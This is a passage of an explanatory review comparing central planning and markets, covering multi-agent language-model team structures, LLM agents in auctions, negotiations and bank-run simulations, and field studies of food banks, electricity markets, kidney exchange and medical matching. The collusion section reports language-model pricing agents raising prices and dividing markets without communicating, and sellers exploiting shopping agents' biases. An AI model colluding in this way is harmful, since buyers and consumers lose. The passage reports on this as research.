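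The marking also partly explains the other teams' very low scores. On some tasks, a correct answer counted as a failure if the supporting evidence had not arrived.

When information has only one path through a team, a failure on that path does less harm if the worker can check the source again. In website administration tasks with one of the models, chains completed 72% of tasks when an observation failed to reach the worker, because the worker could often read the page again. They completed none when the finished evidence was lost, because the worker had by then stopped reading pages.

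### Why the two studies disagree

A team needs a second answer to guard against a bad worker and a second path to guard against a bad connection. The table shows what the final agent should have available in each case.

| Team | One worker is faulty | One message disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Two debaters and a judge | A good answer and a bad one | One answer |
| Chain | Only bad work | Nothing |
| One supervisor and one worker | Only bad work | Nothing |
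| Chain with a second path for evidence | The same bad work twice | The work, by the other path |

Huang and colleagues tested the first column and Zhou and colleagues mainly the second, so some entries are inferences from the designs. The entry for bad work in the last row has indirect support. When Zhou and colleagues altered the information the worker received, both paths carried the resulting mistake, and the second path made almost no difference.

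In both studies, whether a team is called a hierarchy matters less than what the decision-maker can compare. Under the error-detection model described earlier, an orchestrator should therefore catch a larger share of mistakes if it sees several answers that don't all share the same error.

Changing the structure recovered far more failures than changing the model. Zhou and colleagues compared 1,408 matched cases across every combination of three models and three structures. Switching to the flat team turned between 19.3% and 27.0% of failures into successes, while switching to another model recovered between 0.2% and 4.5%. A more capable model can't use evidence that never reaches it, so this result may not apply to teams whose main problem is poor reasoning.

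The second path did not help much with mistakes that nobody noticed. An incomplete message can still look normal, and 76% of the failures caused by such messages gave no immediate warning. Silent failures from incomplete messages and other faults occurred in 16.6% of runs by flat teams and 17.6% of runs by chains. To catch them, an agent has to check that the evidence is complete and fetch it again if it is not.

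Zhou and colleagues added such a check, along with rules for resending messages and ignoring duplicates. They then let the damage spread. Each entry in the table is the number of successes in 18 runs.

| Where the evidence is damaged | Chain, no protection | Chain, protected | Flat, no protection | Flat, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first handoff only | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The first handoff and every attempt to resend | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
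| Every path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows a correlated failure. The team can detect bad evidence by checking it, but can recover only if good evidence is still available.

### How much to delegate

Most of these experiments compare a few fixed structures. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead tested 15 degrees of delegation on a scale from 0 to 1, using the same model and the same five agents throughout.

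At a setting of 0, a central controller plans the whole task, chooses workers and reviews their results. At 1, each agent decides whether to do the work, split it or pass it to another agent, without a controller. At every setting in between, a coordinator splits the task into pieces, assigns each piece at random to either the centralised or the decentralised system, and combines the results. The pieces are small at settings up to 0.5 and larger at higher settings. Within each range, the chance that a piece goes to the decentralised system rises from almost zero to one or very nearly one. At 0.25, for example, the pieces are small and half of them go to the decentralised system on average.

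The table gives average accuracy. General knowledge appears twice because Peng and colleagues tested it with agents that had practised on different material.

| Questions | Central (0) | Decentralised (1) | Best setting in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% at 0.9999 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% at 0.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro), after practice on puzzles | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% at 0.5 |
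| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro), after practice on similar questions | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% at 0.25 and 0.5001 |
| Graduate-level problems (RBench-T) | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% at 0.5001 |
| A further reasoning set (SMFR) | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% at 0.0001 |

An intermediate setting came first in five of the six cases, but Peng and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that mixing the two systems causes the gain. The settings support this warning, since every piece goes to the decentralised system at 0.5 and practically every piece goes to the central one at 0.0001 and 0.5001. Only the best setting for mathematics and one of the two tied settings for general knowledge really mix the two.

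Splitting the task may explain more of the difference in accuracy. The central system does almost all the work at both 0 and 0.0001, but the task is split first only at 0.0001. Moving from 0 to 0.0001 raised accuracy from 21.7% to 75.0% on the puzzles and from 24.3% to 41.1% on the further reasoning set, but lowered it slightly in mathematics. The coordinator also combines the pieces, so splitting is not the only change.

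The comparison also favours intermediate settings because it takes the best of 13, each run only two or three times. Some of the winners will have been lucky, as the optimiser's curse predicts. Luck could more easily explain the 1.5-point lead in the first general-knowledge test than the 17-point lead on the graduate-level problems.

Peng and colleagues injected no faults, so they measured normal performance, not robustness. They found that results generally varied less between repeated runs when the coordinator handed out small pieces of work. With larger pieces, the variance was 1.1 to 4 times as high, possibly because the agents had more choices to make and small early differences had more chances to grow.

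## Experiments with self-interested agents in markets and games

Unlike members of a software-repair team, who all want the program to work, buyers and sellers want different prices, so the result depends heavily on the rules they trade under. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much those rules can achieve when traders have no skill. Their simulated traders named random prices in a double auction, restricted only by a budget rule that stopped them from paying more than an item was worth to them or selling below cost. The traders captured nearly all the possible gains from trade.

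A single pair of traders shows how this can happen. An item costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer. The seller asks for a random price from 40 to 100, and the buyer offers one from 0 to 60. They agree on only 5.6% of attempts, but the chance that they trade within 100 attempts is 99.7%. The budget rule also blocks harmful trades. Without it, a seller with a cost of 60 and a buyer with a value of 40 could each name a random price from 0 to 100. They would agree half the time and lose a combined 20 on each trade.

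Competition can therefore be robust to incompetent traders, as long as they can keep trying and something enforces the budget rule. Language-model agents are more skilled than random traders, but they also try to outwit one another.

### When agents know each other's values

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, ran a double auction with three buyers and three sellers, all running on the same model and instructed to maximise their own gains. Each submitted one price, with no second attempt. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next-highest bid with the next-lowest ask, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if its bid was at least as high as its ask.

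The researchers varied what the agents knew about one another. The table gives the share of possible gains that they achieved.

| Model | Agents know how values and costs rank | Agents know exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

With exact information, sellers on every model asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers on all but one offered prices further below their values. For example, a seller with a cost of 30 who knows that a buyer's value is 90 might ask for 80, while the buyer, who knows the seller's cost, offers 40. The auction still matched the right buyers and sellers. With Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the matched pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains, but many didn't trade because the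 seller asked for more than the buyer offered. This doesn't contradict Gode and Sunder's result, because agents who could bid again might have recovered many of the lost trades.

Haggling also reduced the gains from trade when agents could talk. In another of Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, two agents could exchange up to eight messages to trade two goods. In one market, agent A starts with two units of X and one of Y, and agent B starts with one of X and two of Y. A values each unit of X at 45 and each unit of Y at 55, while B values them at 95 and 5. Swapping two X for two Y gains A 20 and B 180. If A instead holds out until B gives two Y for one X, A gains 65 and B gains 85, so the total gain falls from 200 to 150.

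B would still accept that offer if the alternative was no trade, and an agent that knows B's exact values can work this out. Across 90 such markets, GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the gains with rankings and 90.8% with exact values. Claude Sonnet 5's share rose from 72.1% with rankings to 85.6% with exact values, because it had been missing good trades. With ten goods instead of two, exact values helped nine of the ten models, since good trades were harder to find.

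Agreement alone is a poor measure of success in such negotiations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) report that agents agreed in 98.9% of 9,840 simulated supply-chain negotiations. Erdogan and colleagues found that exact information can produce more agreements but less equal ones. When a GPT-5.1 seller knew the buyer's value and could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it took 97.3% of the gains on average.

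Some agents broke the budget rule. When Claude Sonnet 5 knew nothing about the other side, it tried in 8.9% of single-good negotiations to accept a deal that would have left it worse off than not trading.

### A mediator that maximises the total

Erdogan and colleagues also added a central mediator, a third copy of the model that proposed a trade to maximise the two agents' total gains. Each agent privately accepted or rejected the proposal. When the mediator had both agents' exact values, total gains came close to the maximum. When it had only their rankings or less, the agents did better by negotiating directly, because they could learn about each other's preferences as they talked.

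This result fits Hayek's argument about dispersed information. But the researchers gave the mediator the agents' correct values, so the agents could not mislead it. A mediator that had to ask agents for their values would face the limits Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for trade without a subsidy. The mediated version also used different instructions and a different way of communicating, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of central decision-making.

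### Agents that misprice their own work

A market can use agents' self-knowledge only if they have it. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) calculates that auctions among a set of AI models achieve at least 79.9% of the best possible welfare in equilibrium. A guarantee of this kind assumes that bidders know what winning is worth to them.

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested that assumption on 93 software-repair tasks. Before attempting each task, six models, most of which their developers have since replaced, estimated their chance of success and how many tokens (the units in which models process text) they would use. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each solved 80.6% of the tasks, but GPT-5.2's average estimate was 63.2% and Gemini's was 92.9%. Gemini also estimated that it would use 1,801 tokens per task, but it used about 56,000.

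Fradkin and Krishnan converted these estimates into bids. If a model gets paid only when it succeeds and pays a $2 penalty when it fails, its break-even bid is:

(expected cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

Here p is the model's estimated chance of success. Leaving out the cost of running the model, the formula gives about $0.48 for a model that succeeds 80.6% of the time. GPT-5.2's average estimate gives $1.16 and Gemini's gives $0.15. To win a simulated auction, a bid had to be below a random maximum price between $0 and $1. GPT-5.2 won 5.4% of the auctions and Gemini won 84.6%, although the two models were equally likely to succeed.

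Telling each model about its past results improved its estimates, but average profit barely changed. The models still couldn't tell which particular tasks they would solve.

Fradkin and Krishnan also compared a market with a central router on 50 tasks, using the same six models as workers. In the market, a formula assigned each task according to the workers' bids. With the router, another model read the task and chose a worker. Workers solved 27 tasks with the router and 23 in the market, but they had solved 29 in an earlier run of the same market. The two market runs differed by six tasks, more than the four-task difference between the router and the market, so the test does not establish which is better. The operator also paid all the running costs, so workers had less at stake than in a real market.

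### A town where prices barely moved

Some experiments cover whole markets. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace simulates a market in which agents negotiate on behalf of customers and businesses. Erdogan and colleagues describe a week in December 2025 when Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade the employees' belongings. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

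*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) followed 100 agents for up to 26 simulated weeks in a model of Pokhara, a tourist town in Nepal. The agents earned wages and shopped, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could change. In a demand shock where tourists arrived 12 times as often, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but total wages rose by only 3%, which could be due to chance. Owners changed about 0.3% of the prices on their menus.

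The town's prices barely reflected the change in demand, unlike the price of tin in Hayek's example. Agents who were given 5,000 rupees spent only 3 or 4% of it within two weeks, whereas people typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall.

Regmi and colleagues attribute the fixed prices partly to their own design, since menus came with starting prices that agents rarely considered changing. They didn't test whether a reminder would have helped. The experiment had no version of the town with a central planner, so it shows that a market can adjust badly but not that a planner would adjust better. Giving the agents a different language model changed every outcome the researchers measured, while removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy.

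Fixed prices are a common weakness in simulated societies of language-model agents. According to *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), prices in these simulations seldom result from balancing supply and demand. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) describes how the same small market produced different outcomes under five sets of exchange rules, from a centralised auction to bargaining in pairs.

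### Bank runs, debts and crowdfunding

In markets, each agent can usually walk away from a bad deal. A depositor in a failing bank has less protection, because each withdrawal weakens the bank for those who stay. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, compared ways to prevent such failures in a simulator called FRAIL. They used seven language models in three situations:

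- **Bank run:** in each of 12 rounds, 15 depositors choose whether to withdraw their money. The bank keeps a little cash and must sell long-term assets at a discount to pay out more.
- **Debt rollover:** eight creditors have lent to one borrower, and their loans fall due in pairs in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A creditor whose loan is due can demand payment or extend it by a round. The borrower's assets pay out only from round 4.
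- **Crowdfunding:** 15 backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14. Idle money earns interest, so each backer has a reason to let others pledge first.

The bank and the borrower can pay everyone if people wait. In the bank run, a depositor who stays to the end receives 1.114 for each unit deposited, and one who withdraws receives 1. To pay out 1, the bank must sell assets that would later have been worth 1.33, but it avoids a later payment of only 1.114. Its reserves cover this loss until depositors have withdrawn about 8.5 of the 15 units. If it fails at that point, those who stayed get about 0.84 each. A depositor therefore does better by staying only if they put the risk of failure below about 40%.

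Depositors' expectations about whether a bank will survive can be self-fulfilling, because the bank fails if they all expect it to fail and withdraw their money, and survives if they all expect it to survive and leave their money in.

Fu and colleagues ran each situation under four arrangements:

1. **No mechanism.** Agents see the overall finances one round late and can't communicate.
2. **Paid commitments.** The bank, borrower or project founder offers agents money to promise to stay.
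3. **Central agreements.** The same central player asks for promises without paying for them. Agents who sign can leave after one round's notice.
4. **Coalitions.** The depositors, creditors or backers organise a group themselves. Members can see who else has joined, and may vote to announce the group's total to outsiders. Leaving also requires notice.

The table gives the share of 35 runs that succeeded, with average welfare in brackets. Welfare is the sum of everyone's payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the worst possible total and 1 is the best.

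| Arrangement | Bank survived | Borrower paid all debts | Project launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 23% (0.22) | 17% (0.17) | 77% (0.79) |
| Paid commitments | 54% (0.51) | 51% (0.51) | 97% (0.82) |
| Central agreements | 71% (0.62) | 63% (0.63) | 86% (0.88) |
| Coalitions | 74% (0.74) | 57% (0.56) | 86% (0.92) |

Without a mechanism, 77% of the banks and 83% of the borrowers failed, although nobody had told any agent to cause trouble. Crowdfunding did better because a backer's hesitation does no lasting damage.

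Coalitions, central agreements and paid commitments all helped on average. Paid commitments produced the lowest welfare of the three because the bank or borrower made few offers, since the payments added to its debts. Free promises spread faster, and projects launched in round 1.3 on average with a coalition and 1.8 with a central agreement, compared with 3.3 with paid commitments.

### Why the ranking reverses

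Coalitions did best in bank runs, saving only one more bank than central agreements, and central agreements did best in debt rollover, saving only two more borrowers than coalitions. Both gaps widened when Fu and colleagues repeated the test with four of the models under harsher financial conditions. Coalitions then saved 15 of 20 banks, compared with 6 for central agreements, and central agreements saved 16 of 20 borrowers, compared with 5 for coalitions.

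Fu and colleagues suggest that the best mechanism is the one that secures promises in the rounds when a system is most vulnerable, and that those rounds differ between situations. The simulator's results support this. If any group of depositors holding about 6.5 of the 15 units promises to stay, the bank survives even if everyone else leaves. A coalition that anyone can join therefore suits this situation well. Coalitions secured promises covering 11.9 units on average, compared with 10.2 for central agreements and 8.9 for paid commitments.

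The borrower's survival depends heavily on which creditors make promises. Four creditors can demand payment before the first assets pay out in round 4, and if any two of them do, the borrower becomes insolvent. Promises from the other four don't help in those rounds because their loans are not yet due. A borrower can approach the four early creditors directly, whereas a coalition depends on them choosing to join. This advantage for the borrower's direct approach is inferred from the rules, and the results for one model contradict it. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the borrower failed all five times under central agreements but survived four times out of five with a coalition.

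The two mechanisms also differ in how agents leave and what they can see. Both give agents news before they decide each round, while agents without a mechanism always rely on old figures. The experiment can't separate the effects of this information, the promises, and who organises them.

### What the simulator supplied

The coalitions were decentralised in that agents started them, but they relied on the simulator as a central enforcer, which worked perfectly and at no cost. A depositor who had joined a coalition could not withdraw until the notice period ended, whatever its model output. Agents could withhold information but not falsify it. Outside a simulator, somebody has to write the contracts, check the totals and sue people who break their promises.

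The way agents chose their actions may also have made failure more likely. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator used that probability to draw the action at random. If every depositor reported 10% in every round, 72% of them would have left after 12 rounds, and the bank fails when about 57% of the deposits are gone. A person who is 90% sure about staying would probably stay. This doesn't explain all the failures, because the average probability rose towards 53% when there was no mechanism. The instructions may have contributed to that rise, since they included the warning that "heavy redemptions in previous rounds may indicate elevated risk".

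FRAIL also had no central optimiser. Under the central agreements, the bank asked for promises and any depositor could refuse. A planner that could freeze withdrawals would have saved every bank in the experiment, because every bank could pay if people waited. Freezing withdrawals at an already insolvent bank would trap its depositors, but the simulator had no such banks.

Every agent in a simulation used the same model, including the bank or borrower where it had decisions to make. Li and Hai found that repeated answers from one model are almost perfectly correlated, so 15 depositors running on one model may behave like a single depositor. Without a mechanism, all five banks failed with four of the seven models, while all five survived with DeepSeek. The simulations don't test whether, in a mixed population, a few calm depositors would steady the rest or a few nervous ones would start a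 bank run. Five simulations per model are also too few for a precise estimate, since no successes in five is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

Some results carry over to mixed groups. Erdogan and colleagues paired four models in every combination, and exact information lowered the gains in their one-shot auction by 5 to 15 percentage points for all six pairs.

In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compared ways of sustaining cooperation in social dilemmas, where each player gains by being selfish but all would do better if everyone cooperated. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, contracts and mediation worked particularly well among capable models. In most such games the payoffs are fixed, whereas every withdrawal in FRAIL changed what the remaining depositors stood to gain or lose.

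### Collusion among pricing agents

A coalition of depositors benefits everyone with a stake in the bank, but sellers who form one gain at the expense of buyers. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce at a cost of 10 per unit, and the market price is 100 minus their total output.

| | Total output | Price | Firms' profit | Buyers' gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner who counts everyone | 90 | 10 | 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |
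| Firms compete | 60 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Firms collude | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |

Colluding firms act like a central optimiser whose objective leaves out the buyers. They gain 225 between them, and buyers lose 787.5.

Pricing software can learn to collude without any agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which simple learning programs, each setting its own price, settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found collusion among pricing agents built on language models. Erdogan and colleagues note that the results were sensitive to changes in the agents' instructions, so a company could cause collusion without intending to.

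Firms can also divide up a market. If the two firms in the example made two such products, each would earn 1,800 by competing in both but 2,025 by being the only supplier of one. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided markets in this way on their own. The firms remembered past rounds but could not message each other, so a ban on communication would not have prevented this.

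Buyers who delegate to AI agents may face another risk. In work by Affonso (2026), which *Institutional AI* also reviews, a platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of shopping agents. These strategies harmed consumers even though the platform and sellers had no agreement with one another.

Later studies cover more varied markets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) includes markets with two to four firms and tests language-model agents against learning algorithms and fixed pricing rules. It scores prices from 0 at the competitive equilibrium to 1 at the price that maximises joint profit. A price of 47.5 in the example above would score 0.5.

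Preventing collusion seems to require some kind of central authority. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites experiments by Syrnikov and colleagues as evidence that only strict enforcement of rules curbs it. The review adds that such studies often have just two agents and a fixed way of interacting, which makes collusion easier to sustain than in an open market. In the example, if a third firm could enter while the other two kept to their deal, its most profitable output would be 22.5 units. The price would then fall from 55 to 32.5, lower than when the original two firms competed.

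## Field studies of central allocation and markets

Field studies have examined how food banks, power companies, hospitals and medical students behave under different rules for allocating food, electricity, kidneys and jobs. In a simulation, the researcher decides who takes part, but these participants can withhold what they know, make private deals or stay away.

### Food banks that bid

Manufacturers and distributors give food to Feeding America, an American charity, which shares it out among about 210 regional food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the queue that the charity used until 2005. A food bank moved up the queue if it had received little food relative to the number of poor people in its area. When its turn came, it was offered a truckload and had four to six hours to accept. Refusing the food affected its place in the queue as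 much as taking it. By weight, the queue achieved its aim, since areas with 1% more need received 1.01% more food.

But the food banks got about three quarters of their food directly from other donors, and Feeding America knew little about those supplies or about how much fridge space was left. It once offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. The main difficulty was the centre's lack of information, as in Hayek's account of dispersed knowledge, rather than self-interest, since all the food banks wanted to feed poor people.

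In July 2005 the charity replaced the queue with auctions. Each food bank receives a budget in an internal currency called shares and submits sealed bids for truckloads twice a day. The highest bidder pays what it bid. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks in proportion to need. If they spend 10,000 shares in a day, a food bank with 2% of the total need receives 200.

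Food banks can't buy shares with money, so wealthy local donors give them no advantage in the auction. Smaller food banks can borrow shares without interest, or bid jointly and split a truckload. A food bank can receive up to 2,000 shares for taking a load that nobody wants. Prendergast, who helped design the system, argued for charging winners the second-highest bid, which would have given them less reason to bid strategically. The food banks preferred to pay what they bid because that rule was clearer.

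John Arnold, a food-bank director and another of the designers, told Prendergast at the start that he was a socialist and did not believe in markets, but he became one of the system's keenest users.

Prendergast analysed 64,570 auctions from 2005 to 2011. A pound of cereal sold for as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, although all food had counted equally under the queue. Many food banks had so much produce from other sources that more of it was worth almost nothing to them. The table compares the purchases of food banks that favoured expensive foods with those of food banks that favoured cheap ones, assuming both groups saved the same share of their budgets.

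| Average per food bank, million pounds a year | Cheap food | Expensive food |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix for everyone, as under the queue | 1.91 | 0.573 |
| Food banks that favoured expensive food | 1.15 | 0.685 |
| Food banks that favoured cheap food | 2.30 | 0.514 |

Food banks that favoured expensive food left more of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others. Those that favoured cheap food ended up with 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food than an equal mix would have given them. Prendergast calls the two groups "food rich" and "food poor", but he sorts them by what they bought, not by what they had in stock, so the benefit to the poorest food banks is partly an inference.

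*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Collecting food from closer donors saved another $16 million. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutritional value.

Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds of food, a large increase for a system that had handled 200 to 220 million pounds a year. The auctions may not have caused all of the increase. Prendergast (2016), in a working paper also called *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, says only that supply rose "around the time" of the change. About 12 million pounds a year of the extra food is directly linked to the new rules, which let food banks auction food from their own stocks and keep the shares they earn.

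All the food banks switched from the queue to auctions at once, so none stayed in the queue for comparison. Prendergast found that a better-designed queue, using the information Feeding America had, could have improved somewhat on the old one but would not have come close to matching the auctions. This finding does not cover a central allocator that first collected details of every food bank's stocks. Bids also reflect what food-bank staff want, which may differ from what their clients need.

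Feeding America's auctions suit food distribution partly because more than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a losing bidder can soon try again, but they can't remove scarcity. In 2025, Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* followed a Missouri food bank that won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost a load of baby formula to a New York food bank. The New York food bank bid 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account.

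Feeding America also set up a committee to grant extra shares in emergencies such as a hurricane or the closure of a large local factory. No food bank had appealed to the committee by the time of Prendergast's 2017 article, so the safeguard was still untested.

### Power plants in one auction

In 1999, the United States had 98 control areas that decided which power plants should run. Most were local monopolies, private or public, that relied on engineers' estimates of what each plant cost to run. By 2012, 60 of these areas had handed control of their transmission lines to an independent system operator. Plant owners submit bids to the operator, which runs the cheapest combination of plants that can meet demand without overloading the lines.

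This reform introduced markets but also made the computation more centralised. In the Midwest, one operator took over from 33 control areas. Plant owners choose their bids, and a central optimiser uses them to decide which plants run across the region.

Central computation can find trades that companies negotiating separately miss. Suppose a line can carry 100 megawatts. One company wants to send 150 megawatts east along it, and another wants to send 80 west. The line can't carry the eastward trade alone, but if both trades go ahead, the flows partly cancel and the line carries 70 megawatts. The buyer and seller in the eastward trade may not know about the westward one.

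In *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, Cicala (2022) used hourly records of demand, output and costs from 1999 to 2012. Areas joined electricity markets on 15 different dates. He compared the change in each area's costs over the two years after it joined with the change in costs in areas that hadn't joined.

Cicala measured the extra cost of running expensive plants when the same area had cheaper ones, and the savings from trade between areas. Fuel bills alone would have been misleading, because an area that imports more electricity burns less fuel while another area burns more. Joining a market cut the extra cost by 16% and raised the savings from trade by 55%. Together, these changes saved $3 billion to $5 billion a year, or about 5% of the variable cost of generation in the market areas. Ignoring trade would have put the saving at 8%.

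Neighbouring areas that stayed outside the markets showed no significant change on either measure, so the markets don't seem to have shifted costs onto them. The savings were largest in mild months, when many plants close for maintenance. Cicala suggests that the utilities, which had coordinated supply locally before the markets, had favoured their own interests at such times by running their own expensive plants instead of buying cheaper power from neighbours.

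Fuel prices provide a partial test of robustness. Savings from trade rose by about 68% on days when gas was expensive and 40% when it was cheap. However, the cost of running expensive plants fell somewhat less on days when gas was expensive, and Cicala calls these comparisons exploratory.

The average also hides regional differences, with no clear savings in Texas. The estimate covers only the first two years and plants that already existed, so it leaves out any effect on investment. It also excludes pollution and household electricity prices. The areas that joined may have had more to gain than the rest. About a quarter of American electricity still comes from plants under local control, according to the American Economic Association.

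### How much to schedule centrally

Electricity markets vary in how centralized they are. Ahlqvist, Holmberg and Tangerås (2022), in *A survey comparing centralized and decentralized electricity markets*, explain that every market needs a system operator in real time because supply has to match demand at each moment. The designs differ mainly in their day-ahead planning.

In the centralised electricity markets common in the United States, owners report what it costs to start each plant, keep it running and generate electricity, and the operator schedules every plant. In the decentralised markets common in Europe, a company commits to supplying a certain amount of electricity in a zone and decides which of its plants to use. If two companies own identical plants and only one is needed, a central operator can start just one. Owners deciding separately might start both or neither, although they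 can correct the mistake by trading later in the day.

Studies of reforms in the Americas found that centralised scheduling improved short-run efficiency by 0.5% to 4%. Texas switched to it in December 2010, and estimates of the savings range from about 0.5% of total production costs to 3.9% of costs at thermal plants, which burn fuel such as coal or gas. Texas also introduced separate prices for each point on the grid and shortened its trading periods from 15 minutes to five, so researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from central scheduling.

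Greater efficiency doesn't guarantee that customers benefit. When Colombia adopted central scheduling in 2009, electricity production became more efficient but prices rose, so producers kept the gains.

Central scheduling is also vulnerable to false reports. Plant owners receive extra payments if the electricity price doesn't cover their reported costs of starting and running a plant, which gives them a reason to exaggerate those costs. A JP Morgan subsidiary that did this in California had to pay $410 million in penalties. These payments are normally small, though. In American markets, they averaged between $0.30 and $1.40 per megawatt-hour, compared with electricity prices of $28 to $57.

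The decentralised design has an advantage when conditions change after the daily plan is made. European companies can keep trading as new wind forecasts arrive, while American companies traditionally had to wait for the real-time market. Wind producers who can trade on better forecasts also have a reason to improve them, and forecast errors in Spain roughly halved between 2006 and 2014. PJM, a large operator in the eastern United States, has since begun updating its schedule during the day.

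Ahlqvist and colleagues conclude that central scheduling probably helps most where thermal plants dominate and transmission lines are congested. They are less sure about its long-run effects. A centralised market may have hundreds or thousands of local prices, which makes it harder for a producer to find a buyer who will agree a stable price in advance. That can discourage investment in new plants.

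### Hospitals that keep the easy matches

Some people with kidney failure have a friend or relative willing to donate a kidney but not a biological match. Two such pairs can swap donors. A person who donates to a stranger can also start a chain, in which each patient's donor gives a kidney to the next patient. These exchanges allow about 800 transplants a year in the United States. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, cite an estimate that each transplant is worth more than $1 million, mostly because patients live longer and in better health.

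National kidney exchange platforms can find more matches than one hospital can, yet 62% of exchange transplants involved patients and donors from the same hospital. Many hospitals gave kidneys from easily matched donors to easily matched patients. A donor with blood type O can give to patients of any blood type if their tissue types are compatible, so a national platform could match that donor with a patient who has few other options.

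A hospital can cause this loss even if it cares only about its own patients. Suppose it has two patient-donor pairs that could swap donors, for two transplants. Submitting both pairs to a national platform would make three additional transplants possible, but each of the hospital's own patients would have only a 90% chance of getting one. Its patients would then receive an expected 1.8 transplants instead of 2, so the hospital keeps the pairs and somebody elsewhere misses a transplant.

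The platform's rules create this conflict, because a hospital's reward for submitting a patient is the chance that the patient will be matched. Agarwal and colleagues prove that hospitals overall do best when the reward is the number of additional transplants that a submission makes possible, plus a small adjustment. In the example, the hospital would earn points worth three transplants, enough for its own two patients and a hard-to-match patient. The points affect which patients the platform matches, so nobody has to pay for an organ, which would be illegal.

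Hospitals also bear most of the administrative and financial costs of joining a platform but receive only part of the benefit, a problem that better rewards would not solve. Agarwal and colleagues suggest reimbursing those costs or requiring hospitals to take part.

Researchers estimated the loss by combining records of all American transplants with data from the three largest exchange platforms. They then used the largest platform's patients and matching procedures to calculate how many transplants would come from pools of different sizes. Almost all single-hospital programmes were far too small to be efficient. Fixing both problems could increase exchange transplants by 30% to 63%, or roughly 240 to 500 a year.

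These figures come from a model, since no reform had yet tested the proposals. The data also couldn't show how strongly hospitals would respond to better rewards. Under most assumptions, the loss caused by poor rewards was significant but smaller than the total loss from fragmentation, so new rules alone would probably not recover the full loss.

The country has enough patients and donors for two or three national platforms to operate at close to full efficiency, so the calculations do not support a single national monopoly either.

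### Which matching schemes survived

In Britain in the 1960s, medical students arranged their first hospital posts privately with consultants, the senior doctors who would supervise them. Competition led both sides to make agreements ever earlier, sometimes years ahead. Some students regretted accepting posts too soon, and some broke their promises. Setting a common date for offers merely caused the same problems to occur over a shorter period.

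American hospitals had faced the same problem, and by 1944 they were appointing interns two years in advance. From 1952, students and hospitals instead sent rankings of each other to a national clearinghouse, which computed the matches. Participation was voluntary, but about 95% of graduates took part until the mid-1970s. Britain later adopted the idea in more than a dozen regional schemes, which used various matching rules.

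Roth (1991), in *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*, asked why some of these schemes lasted and others failed. He hypothesised that a scheme needs to produce stable matches to last. A match is stable if nobody has an unacceptable partner and no student and hospital prefer each other to their assigned partners.

A central planner that maximises total welfare can produce an unstable match. Suppose Ann and Ben each need a post, and City and Coast hospitals each have one.

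| Match | Value to student | Value to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ann at City | 10 | 10 |
| Ann at Coast | 9 | 9 |
| Ben at City | 9 | 9 |
| Ben at Coast | 1 | 8 |

Sending Ann to Coast and Ben to City gives a total of 36, the highest possible. But Ann and City would both rather have each other. If they make a private deal, Ben has to go to Coast and the total falls to 29.

A simple procedure finds a stable match in markets like this one. Each student applies to their favourite hospital, which provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and the process repeats until no applications remain. Here, Ann and Ben both apply to City, which keeps Ann, so Ben goes to Coast. The total is only 29, but Ann and City have no reason to avoid the scheme.

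Roth obtained precise rules for seven of the British schemes.

| Type of scheme | Survived | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Based on a procedure that produces stable matches | 2 | 0 |
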